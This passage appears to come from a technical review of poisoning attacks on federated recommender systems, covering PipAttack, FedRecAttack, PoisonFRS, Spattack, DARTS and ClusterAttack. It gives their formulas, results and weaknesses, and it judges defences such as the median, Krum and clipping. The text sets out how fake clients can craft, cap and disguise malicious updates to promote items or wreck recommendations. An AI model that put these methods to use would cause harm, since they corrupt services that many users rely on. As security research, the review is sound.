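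$$g(x) = \begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ e^x - 1 & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

If the lowest score on the list is 0.60 and the target's is 0.40, then $x$ is 0.20 and the slope of $g$ is 1, so the attacker pushes at full strength. The slope falls to 0.95 when the target's score reaches 0.65, and would fall to 0.14 at 2.60. The attacker therefore pushes less hard as the target's score rises further above the lowest score on the list. Rong and colleagues say this keeps the damage to other recommendations small.

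The attacker computes the false gradients by differentiating the loss. For each user, these gradients move the target item's embedding in the direction of the estimated user embedding and move the embedding of the lowest-scoring item on the list the opposite way. This raises the target's score and lowers the score of the item it needs to displace. The attacker repeats the calculation every round and looks only one round ahead, because later effects depend on gradients that honest clients have not yet sent.

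### Dividing the gradient among malicious clients

The result is one large gradient with a row for each item. If a single client uploaded it, the size of the rows and the number of items would reveal that the client was malicious, so Rong and colleagues divide the gradient among several clients under two limits.

The first limit caps the length of each row at $C = 1$. Honest clients add privacy noise scaled to the same bound, so the cap keeps malicious rows within the normal range of sizes. Suppose the target's row has a length of 2.5. The first two malicious clients each upload a row of length 1, and the third uploads the remaining 0.5. The server adds the uploads together, which gives the full 2.5.

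The second limit is the cap of 60 items per client, which makes a malicious client resemble a typical honest user. A malicious client's set always contains the target items, and the attacker draws the rest at random, favouring items whose rows in the false gradient have large norms. The client keeps the same set in later rounds, much as an honest device in this system draws its negatives only once, before training starts.

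The limit on items reduces the attack's success very little. With caps of 20 to 100 items, ER@5 on MovieLens-100K stayed between 0.94 and 0.95. The limits cover only the size of the rows and the number of items, so they don't ensure that a client's items form a plausible viewing history.

### FedRecAttack's results

ER@5 on MovieLens-100K was 0.94 when 5 per cent of users were malicious and 1 per cent of interactions were public. The table shows Rong and colleagues' results for other shares of malicious users, also with 1 per cent of interactions public.

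| Malicious users | MovieLens-100K | MovieLens-1M | Steam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.001 | not tested | not tested |
| 2% | 0.004 | not tested | not tested |
| 3% | 0.70 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 5% | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |

On MovieLens-100K, the attack fails with about 20 malicious clients and succeeds with about 30. The cap on row length is a plausible reason. Honest devices lower the target's score when they draw it as a negative, and a small group of capped clients may not be able to raise it enough to offset this.

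Simpler attacks did much worse on the MovieLens datasets. With 5 per cent malicious users, faking interactions with the target and the most popular films gave an ER@5 of 0.001 on MovieLens-100K and 0.04 on MovieLens-1M. The same method reached 0.72 on Steam, which averages 31 interactions per user, compared with 106 on MovieLens-100K and 166 on MovieLens-1M. Rong and colleagues observe that sparser data are easier to poison.

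The attack barely affected accuracy. On MovieLens-1M, HR@10 fell from 0.594 to 0.590 with 10 per cent malicious users, and to 0.580 with 40 per cent.

Raising the share of public interactions from 1 to 2 per cent increased ER@5 on MovieLens-100K only slightly, from 0.94 to 0.98, and 10 per cent gave 0.99. With no public interactions, ER@5 was 0 on all three datasets. The attacker then has no data to fit the user embeddings to, so its estimates are random. They point in all directions, and their contributions to the target item's gradient largely cancel.

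Random estimates of users' preferences can work against a neural recommender. In *Poisoning Deep Learning Based Recommender Model in Federated Learning Scenarios*, Rong, He and Chen (2022) used random vectors instead of public interactions and got ER@5 close to 1 on MovieLens-1M with 0.5 per cent malicious users. Their attack also poisons the shared network, which can learn to give the target a high score for almost any user embedding. When Zhang, Li and colleagues tested the attack on matrix factorisation, which has no such network, almost no users on MovieLens-1M were recommended the target.

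### How realistic the assumptions are

Zhang, Li and colleagues consider the outside information in both attacks unrealistic. This seems too strong for popularity, since music services publish charts and shopping sites show sales figures, as Zhang, Huang and colleagues point out. Their experiments give the attacker more information than this, however, because the datasets have no charts and they took the popularity labels from the full interaction records. A real attacker would have rougher labels, particularly for little-known items.

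But the attacker may not need popularity charts. Zhang, Li and colleagues designed an attack that identifies popular items by how far their embeddings move between rounds, as well as a defence against it. When they ran PipAttack without popularity data and with 5 per cent malicious users, it still put the target item in the top ten for 17 to 45 per cent of users with matrix factorisation, and for all users with the neural recommender.

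FedRecAttack depends much more on its outside information, which a film site with signed reviews would provide but a shop that publishes only anonymous sales totals would not. Yin and colleagues object that an attacker would have to crawl the whole site, which is expensive and easy to detect. A partial crawl might be enough, since the attack needs only 1 per cent of interactions. A more serious concern is that Rong and colleagues chose the public interactions at random from each user's history. Real likes and comments come disproportionately from a few active users, and people may not comment on things they would rather keep private. The experiments don't show how well the attack works with such a skewed sample.

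The assumed number of malicious clients is harder to justify. PipAttack's 10 per cent means about 600 compromised devices on MovieLens-1M, and would mean 100,000 on a service with a million users. FedRecAttack's 3 per cent would still mean 30,000 on such a service, though these could be new accounts rather than compromised devices. Rong and colleagues called PipAttack's 10 per cent close to unaffordable, and Yin and colleagues later found that both attacks had little or no effect in most tests where at most 0.5 per cent of users were fake.

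## Promoting an item with a few fake accounts and no user data (PoisonFRS)

In PoisonFRS, which Yin and colleagues published in 2024, the attacker opens fake accounts with no history and uses only the item embeddings that the server sends to every client. The attacker doesn't need popularity charts or public interactions. On a Yelp dataset with 14,575 users, about seven fake accounts were enough to put an item that almost nobody had rated into the top five for 73 per cent of users.

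PipAttack and FedRecAttack compute their false gradients from a loss that contains user embeddings, so the attacker has to obtain or estimate some. PoisonFRS, by Yin and colleagues, avoids this by not training at all. The attacker chooses the target item's embedding in advance, and each fake account keeps sending the difference between that embedding and the current one.

### Guessing which items are popular

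The fake accounts join at round 50 of 300, when the item embeddings already reflect people's tastes. The attacker averages all the item embeddings, takes the dot product of each item's embedding with this average, and picks the five items with the lowest results. Yin and colleagues reason that most items are unpopular, so the average resembles an unpopular item's embedding, and popular items' embeddings should be very different from it.

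Training moves the items a user has chosen along that user's vector $p$ and unchosen items the opposite way. Popular items therefore drift in the direction of the average user embedding $\bar p$, and rarely chosen items drift against it. If the server averages the updates for each item separately, a rarely chosen item moves about as far in a round as a popular one. Most items are rarely chosen, so the average item embedding ends up pointing away from $\bar p$.

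Suppose a catalogue has two popular items, at (0.2, 0.6) and (−0.2, 0.4), and eight unpopular ones, all at (0, −0.25). The average of all ten is (0, −0.1). Its dot product is −0.06 with the first popular item, −0.04 with the second, and 0.025 with each unpopular item, so the two items with the lowest dot products are the popular ones.

This reasoning fails if the server sums each item's updates instead of averaging them, as in Rong and colleagues' system. Every training pair then adds some multiple of $p$ to one item's embedding and subtracts the same amount from another's, so the sum of all the embeddings doesn't change. In the first section's example with two films, the embeddings summed to (0.8, 0.4) both before and after the update. Apart from regularisation and noise, the average embedding would stay at its random starting value and reveal almost nothing about popularity.

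The guess could also be wrong in a small catalogue whose items are about equally popular, or early in training. On Yelp, the attack worked better when it began at round 150 or 200 than at round 50, although an attacker who waits too long has too few rounds left.

### Building the target embedding

The attacker averages the embeddings of the five items and multiplies the result by a factor $\lambda$, set to 10:

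$$v_t' = \frac{\lambda}{5}\sum_{i \in \text{five items}} v_i$$

In the small catalogue, the average of the two popular items is (0, 0.5). Two users with the embeddings (1, 0.5) and (−1, 0.5) would both score an item there at 0.25, below their favourites, which score 0.5 for one and 0.4 for the other. Multiplying the average by 10 moves the target to (0, 5), where it scores 2.5 with both users, above every other item.

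Scaling lowers the target's score for a user who dislikes popular items. Someone with the embedding (0.5, −0.2) would score the target −0.1 before scaling and −1 after it. This probably explains why the attack levels off on Yelp. With seven fake accounts, the target was in the top five for 73 per cent of users and in the top 50 for 74 per cent, so about a quarter of users did not have it even in their top 50.

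In each round, a fake account uploads $v_t' - v_t$, where $v_t$ is the target's current embedding. If one fake account and nine honest devices update the item and the server takes the average, the fake upload closes a tenth of the remaining gap. At that rate, 22 rounds would close about 90 per cent of it. The honest updates counteract this, but they are ordinary small training steps, whereas the fake upload is as large as the gap.

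The attacker doesn't need to choose the settings precisely. On Yelp, success was low with $\lambda = 1$ and stopped improving once $\lambda$ reached about 10. Using only one popular item put the target in the top five for less than 60 per cent of users. Using five gave the best result, about 75 per cent, and using more did somewhat worse, probably because the extra items were less popular.

### Filler items

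An account that only updated one item would be conspicuous, so each fake account also updates 59 filler items per round. It records all the embeddings when the attack begins and later picks as fillers the items whose embeddings have moved farthest since then. It tries to pull these items back to where they were so that they don't overtake the target.

The published formula has the sign reversed. If a coordinate was 0.4 at the start and is now 0.5, the account should send −0.1, but the formula gives +0.1, which would push the item farther from its starting point. This may be a misprint, and it probably matters little for the results. On Yelp, the attack worked about equally well with anywhere from 0 to 199 filler items, so the fillers serve mainly to disguise the attack.

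### Comparison with eight other attacks

Yin and colleagues compared PoisonFRS with FedRecAttack, PipAttack and six other attacks. Five of the six come from research on centralised recommenders. They give each fake account an invented history containing the target plus random items, popular items, a mixture of the two, or items chosen by a model. The sixth, PSMU, was designed for federated recommenders. It generates random histories, trains user embeddings on them and promotes the target to these imaginary users.

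The table shows HR@5 when the server takes a plain average. The target was always the item with the fewest ratings.

| Dataset | Fake users | Accounts | PoisonFRS | FedRecAttack | PipAttack | Best of the other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 0.05% | 2 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Steam | 0.5% | 19 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Yelp | 0.05% | 7 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Yelp | 0.5% | 73 | 0.77 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
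| MovieLens-10M | 0.05% | 35 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MovieLens-10M | 0.5% | 349 | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.05% | 69 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| MovieLens-20M | 0.5% | 692 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

FedRecAttack reached an HR@5 of 0.91 on Steam with about four accounts, which is better than its designers' tests would suggest. Rong and colleagues used at least 3 per cent of users, or more than 100 accounts, on the same dataset. A likely reason for the difference is that the server in their tests adds up capped gradients, so a few accounts have little effect on the total.

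The older attacks come closer to PoisonFRS when the attacker has many fake accounts. With 10 per cent fake users on Yelp, the attack that mixes popular and random items reached 0.62, FedRecAttack 0.56 and PipAttack 0.24, compared with 0.81 for PoisonFRS.

### Results under robust aggregation

The next table shows HR@5 for PoisonFRS with 0.03 per cent fake users, the smallest share that Yin and colleagues tested. HiCS is a defence designed for federated recommenders.

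| Dataset | Accounts | Average | Median | Trimmed mean | Clipping | Krum | HiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Yelp | 4 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| MovieLens-10M | 21 | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.19 | 0.98 | 0.38 |
| MovieLens-20M | 42 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On Steam, a single account among 3,753 users was enough under every rule, probably because so few honest devices update such an obscure item.

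The three weak results on MovieLens-10M fit this explanation. If each device draws one random negative for every item its user chose, about 940 devices on MovieLens-10M would draw a given item, against about 750 on MovieLens-20M and 22 on Steam or Yelp. The 21 fake accounts on MovieLens-10M would then be about 2 per cent of the clients updating the target, the smallest share in the table. But the protection disappeared with 14 more accounts. At 0.05 per cent fake users, every rule gave at least 0.98 on Steam and both MovieLens datasets. On Yelp, the median gave 0.70, Krum 0.68 and HiCS 0.74.

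### How far the results carry over

Targeting the least-rated item makes the attack harder because the item starts with low scores, but easier because it has the fewest honest devices updating it. The experiments don't cover popular items, where the fake updates would have to compete with many more honest ones. The results are therefore most relevant to someone promoting a new or obscure product.

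The attack was also simulated on stored datasets, with no identity checks on new accounts and no users reacting to the recommendations. The tables show how widely the target item was recommended but not how accurate the other recommendations remained.

Yin and colleagues claim that the server cannot detect the attack, and support this with two checks:

- **Number of items.** On Yelp, one fake account updated 83 different items over the whole attack. Genuine users updated between 28 and 2,046, with a mean of 76.
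- **Appearance of the updates.** In a t-SNE plot, which arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that similar ones stay close together, the fake updates for the target were mixed in with the genuine ones.

These checks leave out things a server could easily examine. The attack aims to make the target's embedding ten times as long as the average embedding of several popular items, and the server can see this without inspecting any client. Fake accounts active in the same round also send identical updates for the same 60 items. Yin and colleagues suggest adding random noise to each upload, and found that this didn't weaken the attack on Yelp. But the noise doesn't change which items the accounts update, so accounts with matching lists would still stand out.

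The noise could even make them easier to find. With the learning rate of 0.05, a genuine update from one pair of items is less than 0.05 times the length of the user embedding. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in every coordinate, so it would usually be far larger. Because genuine updates are so small, the clipping limit of 3 also looks high, and a lower limit might have protected more than one dataset.

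Yin and colleagues also name Amazon Personalize as a platform where this kind of attack is possible, which appears to be a mistake. According to AWS's *Importing training data into Amazon Personalize datasets*, businesses import their customers' interactions into the service, and in AWS's tutorial, the model is then trained on the imported data. This training is centralised, so customers' devices don't receive item embeddings or send updates. Fake accounts could still submit false clicks, but PoisonFRS needs both the embeddings and the updates.

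PoisonFRS did much worse in an independent test. Yan, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Subgroup Poisoning*, ran it on three datasets with 0.1 or 0.2 per cent malicious users. It failed completely on MovieLens-100K and Steam. On MovieLens-1M, it got the promoted item into the top five for about 10 per cent of one group of users and almost nobody else.

Differences between the two set-ups could explain this. Yan and colleagues used a neural recommender, in which multiplying an embedding by 10 doesn't multiply its score by 10. They trained for only 30 rounds, so the attack could not have started at round 50. Their server also multiplied each upload by a learning rate of 0.001, which would have shrunk the false updates a thousandfold unless the attacker scaled them up first. PoisonFRS therefore seems to depend on matrix factorisation, how the server combines updates, or both.

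### Promoting an item to one group of users

Yan and colleagues tested PoisonFRS as a baseline for their own attack, Spattack, which promotes an item to some users while hiding it from the rest. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use the same name for a separate set of attacks on sparse aggregation. Yan and colleagues give the example of a company that wants to recommend health supplements only to older people. Younger people would be more likely to notice the recommendations and complain about them, and reaching fewer people also does less damage to the recommender's accuracy.

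The attacker doesn't know users' ages, so they define the group by the items its members have chosen, such as medicines and walking sticks. Each malicious client then works in two steps.

It begins by inventing two kinds of user. For a member of the target group, it fits a user embedding to a history containing the chosen items and others with similar embeddings, and treats the promoted item as one the user has not chosen. For everyone else, it fits an embedding to random items. The two embeddings can end up close together, because real tastes overlap, so the client adds a penalty that pushes them apart:

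$$L_{\text{dis}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[\max(0,\ \delta - \lVert u_t - u_n \rVert)\big]^2$$

Here $u_t$ and $u_n$ are the invented embeddings for the target group and for everyone else. If $\delta = 5$ and the two embeddings are 3 apart, the penalty is 2. It falls to 0 once they are at least 5 apart.

The client then holds both embeddings fixed and computes gradients for the promoted item and the shared network. These gradients raise the item's predicted probability for the target group, lower it for everyone else, and move the item's embedding closer to the embeddings of the items that define the group. During training, the client rebalances promotion and demotion based on how the item ranks for its two invented users.

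The attack reached the whole target group on all three datasets:

| Dataset | Malicious clients | Target group, top 5 | Others, top 5 | Others, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-100K | 2 | 100% | 6% | 38% |
| MovieLens-1M | 6 | 100% | 4% | 12% |
| Steam | 8 | 100% | 6% | 58% |

The targeting is much less precise in a top-ten list, particularly on Steam, where more than half of the other users saw the item. The MovieLens-100K group also seems to have been tiny, since success rates of 42.86 and 85.71 per cent elsewhere in the results correspond to three and six users out of seven. The groups consisted of people who had chosen certain films or games, so the experiments don't show that an attacker could single out older people.

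The attack depends heavily on the penalty that pushes the two embeddings apart. Without it, the promoted item appeared in only 28 per cent of the target group's top-five lists on MovieLens-1M and 20 per cent on Steam.

The median stopped the attack completely on both MovieLens datasets, but Yan and colleagues consider it impractical because it made recommendations less accurate. HR@10, the accuracy measure, fell from 8.2 to 6.9 per cent on MovieLens-100K and from 7.9 to 6.9 per cent on MovieLens-1M. On Steam, the median reduced accuracy and gave no protection. The item still reached the whole target group, and its share of other users' top-five lists rose from 6 to 42 per cent.

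Among the other defences, the trimmed mean left the attack at 86 per cent on MovieLens-100K and 100 per cent on the other two datasets. Norm clipping reduced it to 60 per cent on MovieLens-1M and 33 per cent on Steam, but the item was still in the top ten for everyone in the Steam group.

### Attacking recommenders that predict the next item

The attacks described so far all target recommenders that give each user an embedding. A sequential recommender instead predicts a person's next item from the items they have already chosen, in order. It uses the embeddings of those items in place of a user embedding, so an attacker with a real history on a compromised device can run the whole model on that history.

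Qin, Luo and Chu (2025), in *DARTS*, use such histories to promote an item. The malicious client downloads the model and proceeds as follows:

1. It computes how strongly the embedding of each item in the history affects the prediction of the target, and selects the item with the largest effect.
2. It moves that item's embedding in the direction that makes the target more likely. The result usually doesn't match any real item, so the client looks for real items that are close to it and not too different from the original.
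3. It tries up to nine of these as replacements and keeps the one that gives the target the highest score.
4. It computes gradients that train the model to predict the target after the altered history.

A second loss brings the target's embedding closer to the average embedding of the history than to the embeddings of 100 random items the user has not chosen. The client uploads the gradients of both losses together. The second loss had almost no effect on its own, so most of the attack's success comes from training on the altered history.

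Qin and colleagues tested the attack on SASRec, which reads a user's history in one direction, and BERT4Rec, which uses the items on both sides of a position. With 0.1 per cent malicious clients, SASRec was highly vulnerable, while BERT4Rec was almost unaffected. With 1 per cent, the attack on BERT4Rec reached an ER@5 of 0.95 on MovieLens-1M (about 60 malicious clients) and 0.93 on Steam (about 38). They attribute the difference between the models to BERT4Rec using context from both sides, but they didn't isolate this from the models' other differences.

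The exact figures for SASRec are uncertain. With six malicious clients on MovieLens-1M, the paper gives an ER@5 of 0.89 in its main results and 0.99 in its tests of defences. With three, they are 0.67 and 0.97. *DV-FSR* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, gives the higher figures throughout. All these figures somewhat overstate how easy promotion would be in practice, because the researchers ranked the target against 1,000 random items instead of the full catalogue. A place in the top five of that sample corresponds roughly to the top 19 of MovieLens-1M's 3,706 films.

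The attack reduced accuracy somewhat. With six malicious clients on MovieLens-1M, the share of users whose held-out film appeared in their top ten recommendations fell from 10.6 to 9.3 per cent.

Adversarial training, which prepares a model for altered histories, barely reduced the attack's success. Qin and colleagues also tested their own defence, mixed-RFA, which combines the average with a type of median. On MovieLens-1M, it reduced ER@5 to 0 with three malicious clients and to 0.39 with six, but with twelve the attack reached every user. On Steam, ER@5 under mixed-RFA was 0.06 with about four malicious clients and 0.95 with about eight. They did not test the ordinary coordinate-wise median.

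## Why robust aggregation fails for rarely used items

The median's error stays bounded only while fewer than half of the updates it combines are malicious. In a recommender, this condition must hold for each item separately, and most items get few honest updates. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues analysed this weakness and designed a family of untargeted attacks, called Spattack, to exploit it. In this section, Spattack means these attacks, not Yan and colleagues' later attack of the same name.

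### A breakdown point for each item

Counting a zero for every client that didn't train on an item makes the median zero, as in the earlier example with 50 of 1,000 devices. On Steam, zeros would make up an even larger share of the values, since the average game has only 22 interactions among 3,753 users.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the rule to one item at a time:

$$v_j \leftarrow v_j - \eta \cdot \mathrm{AGR}\big(\{g_j^i : i \in U_j\}\big)$$

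Here $v_j$ is the embedding of item $j$, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $U_j$ is the set of clients that trained on the item, $g_j^i$ is the gradient that client $i$ sent for it, and AGR is the aggregation rule.

Suppose an item gets $x$ honest updates and $m$ malicious ones. The malicious share is $m/(x+m)$, so a rule with breakdown point $\alpha$ loses its guarantee once

$$\frac{m}{x+m} \ge \alpha, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad x \le \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,m$$

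For the median, $\alpha$ is ½, so the condition is $x \le m$. For a trimmed mean that drops the top and bottom fifth of the values, $\alpha$ is ⅕, so $m$ malicious clients can break any item that receives up to $4m$ honest updates.

Suppose four honest clients send 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.3 for one coordinate of a film's embedding, and every malicious client sends −1. With three malicious clients, the median is 0.1, which is a value an honest client sent. With five, the median is −1. The same five clients could barely shift the median for a film with 500 honest updates, although the server uses the same rule for both films.

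An item can be manipulated even below its breakdown point. If honest users disagree about a film and send −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, the median is 0. Adding two malicious values of 1 moves it to 0.1, and if the attacker repeats this every round, the embedding drifts steadily in the attacker's direction. This may be how PoisonFRS succeeded against the median on Steam with a single account.

### The power-law proposition

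In most catalogues, a few items are very popular and the rest have few users. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues model this with a power law, in which the probability that an item has $x$ interactions is

$$p(x) = C x^{-\beta}$$

The exponent $\beta$ sets how quickly popular items become rare, and the constant $C$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Integrating from $x$ upwards gives the share of items with more than $x$ interactions, which is $\frac{C}{\beta-1}x^{1-\beta}$. The items that an attacker can break are those below the threshold $\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\tilde n$, where $\tilde n$ is the number of malicious clients. Their share of the catalogue is therefore at least

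$$1 - \frac{C}{\beta-1}\left(\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\tilde n\right)^{1-\beta}$$

The formula's result depends on how many malicious clients there are compared with the number of people who use a typical item, and the total number of honest clients doesn't appear in it.

In the paper's Steam example, if 5 per cent of the 3,950 clients are malicious, each game can receive up to 197 malicious updates. About 97 per cent of the games have fewer than 200 interactions, and the median would fail for nearly all of them. If all 197 malicious clients targeted a game with the average 22 interactions, 90 per cent of its updates would come from the attacker.

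Zhang, Zhang and colleagues took the 97 per cent figure directly from the data and don't give values for $C$ and $\beta$. If the power law holds from one interaction upwards, then $C = \beta - 1$, and a $\beta$ of about 1.66 reproduces their figure. With the same $\beta$, 37 malicious clients, or 1 per cent, could still break about 91 per cent of the games, because most of the catalogue is so rarely used.

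These percentages are shares of items, though, and the items for which robust aggregation still works are the ones people use most. About 154 Steam games, or 3 per cent, have at least 200 interactions each. Together they account for at least 30,800 of the dataset's 114,713 interactions, or more than a quarter.

### Limits on items per client, and sampled negatives

The Steam calculation assumes that every malicious client updates all 5,134 games, which would make it easy to spot.

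If each client can update at most 60 items, as in FedRecAttack, an attacker with 197 clients could send 11,820 item updates per round. Spread evenly over the catalogue, these would give each game about 2.3 malicious updates, enough to break only games with one or two honest updates. The attacker could instead target fewer games, but breaking a game under the median takes at least as many malicious updates as honest ones. The broken games together could therefore account for at most 11,820 interactions, about 10 per cent of the total.

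Even this estimate overstates the attacker's advantage, because the Steam calculation appears to leave out sampled negatives. The paper's notation includes them, since it defines a user's items as everything in the local training data, whether or not the user interacted with it, but the 97 per cent figure counts only real interactions. The experiments follow Rong and colleagues' system, where sampled negatives add about 22 honest updates for the average Steam game, and nearly as many for a game that hardly anyone plays.

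How much this matters depends on the attacker:

- **197 clients, no cap.** The threshold falls from 197 interactions to about 175. On the power law above, the share of breakable games stays at about 97 per cent.
- **37 clients, no cap.** The threshold falls from 37 to about 15, and the share from 91 to roughly 83 per cent.
- **197 clients, 60 items each.** An even spread gives 2.3 malicious updates against 22 or more honest ones, so almost no game reaches the breakdown point. If the attacker concentrates on the least-used games, each one takes at least 23 updates, and the attacker can break about 500 games, a tenth of the catalogue.

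The claim that a few malicious clients can break most items therefore depends on letting them update far more items than a typical user does.

The calculation also assumes that every client takes part in every round. Many systems instead pick a random batch of clients each round, so the number training on any one item is small and erratic. Suppose 25 honest and 20 malicious clients train on an item, and each has a one-in-ten chance of being picked in a given round. The malicious clients would outnumber the honest ones in about three rounds out of ten, despite being a minority overall.

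### Four versions of the attack

The four versions differ in whether the attacker knows the honest gradients and whether each malicious client can update only a limited number of items.

| Version | Knows honest gradients | Items per client | What each malicious client sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-D | Yes | No limit | An equal share of the honest gradients' sum, with the sign reversed |
| O-S | Yes | Capped | The same, for a sample of items |
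| L-D | No | No limit | Random noise, identical for all malicious clients |
| L-S | No | Capped | The same, for a sample of items |

An attacker with full knowledge can make the malicious updates cancel the honest ones. If three honest devices send 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, two malicious clients send −0.3 each. The sum is 0, so the embedding doesn't move under the plain average. A single malicious client could do the same by sending −0.6. Under the median, once the reversed gradients are the majority, the server picks one of them and trains the item in the wrong direction.

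An attacker who only opens accounts cannot read every honest gradient, so the paper treats this as a worst case. The noise versions don't need that access. Each coordinate of the noise has mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The malicious clients can act as a block by sending identical copies.

The cap in the two limited versions is much higher than 60 because it equals the number of interactions of the most active honest user, and even the average user has more than 100 on both MovieLens datasets. Each malicious client draws its items at random, favouring popular ones, so rare items, which are the easiest to attack, get fewer malicious updates.

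### Results under the defences

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested the attacks on matrix factorisation recommenders trained for 200 epochs, with the attack running from the start. The next table shows HR@5, which here measures accuracy, with 5 per cent malicious clients (49 on MovieLens-100K, 317 on MovieLens-1M and 197 on Steam). Random ranking would score about 0.05. The figures for no attack are calculated from the percentage drops in the paper.

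| Attack | ML-100K, median | ML-100K, clipping | ML-1M, median | ML-1M, clipping | Steam, median | Steam, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| O-D | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| O-S | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| L-D | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| L-S | 0.22 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.07 |

Every version of the attack destroyed the Steam recommender under both defences. This fits the condition $x \le m$. To match the number of honest users of an average item, the attacker needs clients equal to about 6.3 per cent of the user base on MovieLens-100K, 4.5 per cent on MovieLens-1M and only 0.6 per cent on Steam.

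With 1 per cent malicious clients, the median still worked on the MovieLens datasets. Under O-D, HR@5 was 0.23 on MovieLens-100K and 0.30 on MovieLens-1M, but on Steam it fell from 0.28 to 0.17. With 3 per cent malicious clients, HR@5 fell to 0.15 on MovieLens-100K and to 0.04 on both MovieLens-1M and Steam.

Several of the results are well below those of random ranking. Large noise probably gives the broken items extreme scores, some very high and some very low, so a popular film with an intact embedding and a moderate score falls in the middle of the list and rarely reaches the top five. An attacker can therefore spoil recommendations of popular items without breaking their embeddings.

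Clipping worked best against noise on the MovieLens datasets. A noise vector with 32 coordinates has a length of about 5.7, so a clipping limit shortens it a lot. This protection depends partly on the attacker's choice of noise and weakened as the number of malicious clients grew. When 15 per cent of clients were malicious, HR@5 under L-D was 0.11 on both datasets.

The trimmed mean and Krum did no better than the median. Under O-D with 3 per cent malicious clients, the trimmed mean scored 0.06 on MovieLens-100K and 0.04 on the other two datasets, and Krum scored 0.03 to 0.04 on all three. The researchers didn't test either rule against the capped versions, because both rules need a fixed number of malicious updates per item and the capped attacks send a different number to each. A real server would have the same problem, since it can't know how many of an item's updates are malicious.

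Robust rules also lower recommendation accuracy when nobody attacks. On Steam, HR@5 was 0.57 with the plain average, 0.28 with the median and about 0.26 with Krum. A likely reason is that most updates for a rarely played game come from devices that drew it as a negative sample. A game with five players gets about 22 such updates, so the median tends to discard the five players' updates as outliers.

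The plain average offers no protection. On MovieLens-100K, a single O-D client among 943 honest users cut HR@10 from 0.41 to 0.10, about what random ranking would give. One client cut it to 0.25 with the cap and had almost no effect under the median.

The attacks also worked on FedGNN, a recommender that adds a graph neural network to the embeddings. The attacker poisoned only the item embeddings, not the network's weights, which all clients update. With 10 per cent malicious clients, the attack did more damage under the median than under the plain average. When most of the updates to an item are malicious, the median takes its value from them, while the average still includes the honest updates. Adding differential-privacy noise to the clients' gradients did not stop the attack.

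### Evidence from other attacks

Zhang, Li and colleagues reached the same conclusion while studying how attackers promote items. They found that existing defences work only if honest gradients outnumber malicious ones for each item, which is not the case when the target is obscure. In their system, too, devices draw one negative per positive, so the honest updates to an obscure item come mostly from users who have never chosen it.

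The median's mixed results against the subgroup attack also fit this explanation. It stopped the attack on both MovieLens datasets when only two to six clients were malicious, but Yan and colleagues report that it became ineffective once about 1 per cent of clients were malicious.

### Possible countermeasures

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues leave designing an aggregation rule for rarely used items to future work. The condition $m/(x+m) \ge \alpha$ suggests three ways to protect an item: reducing $m$, increasing $x$, or no longer relying on a majority.

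A server could reduce $m$ by making accounts harder to open or by limiting how many items each client may update. The capped attacks partly test such a limit, and they show that a limit set to match the most active user is too loose. A limit of 60 would restrict the attacker much more but would also discard most of the honest data on MovieLens-1M, where the average user has 166 interactions, not counting negatives.

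Increasing $x$ is difficult. The server could accumulate an item's updates over several rounds to even out the random batches, but malicious updates would accumulate at the same rate. Devices could draw more negatives, but the extra updates would all come from people who haven't chosen the item, making the median even less likely to reflect the few who have. The experiments don't test either option.

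Yan and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, combining the median with a few of the updates closest to it to recover some of the accuracy that the median loses. This might help on items with an honest majority, but if most of an item's updates are malicious, the median and its nearest neighbours are malicious too. Qin and colleagues' defence, Mixed-RFA, draws on the geometric median, which also needs an honest majority. They tested it only against attacks that promote an item.

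Zhang, Li and colleagues avoid the majority problem by changing how honest devices train instead of how the server combines their updates. However, they designed their defence to stop item promotion, which is not the aim of an untargeted attacker who sends noise.

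## Defences built for federated recommenders

UNION, which predates the defence by Zhang, Li and colleagues, also protects a recommender by changing how honest devices train. Yu, Liu and colleagues introduced it in *Untargeted Attack against Federated Recommendation Systems via Poisonous Item Embeddings* (2022), together with ClusterAttack, the untargeted attack it is mainly meant to stop. They describe UNION as the first defence specialised for federated recommenders.

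### ClusterAttack

ClusterAttack pulls the item embeddings together into a few dense groups. Any given user then scores all the items in a group almost equally, so small disturbances are enough to reorder them. When the server picks a malicious client, the client takes these steps:

1. It divides the item embeddings into $K$ groups using k-means, a standard clustering method that assigns each point to the nearest of $K$ centres.
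2. It computes the gradient that shrinks the groups, using the loss

$$L_{\text{attack}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K}\ \sum_{v_j \in C_i} \lVert v_j - c_i \rVert^2$$

where $C_i$ is a group of items and $c_i$ is its centre.

3. It shortens each item's gradient to a plausible length. The limit for each item is the mean length of the gradients that the compromised devices would honestly have sent, plus a random 0 to 3 standard deviations.
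4. It uploads the result, along with honest gradients for the rest of the model.

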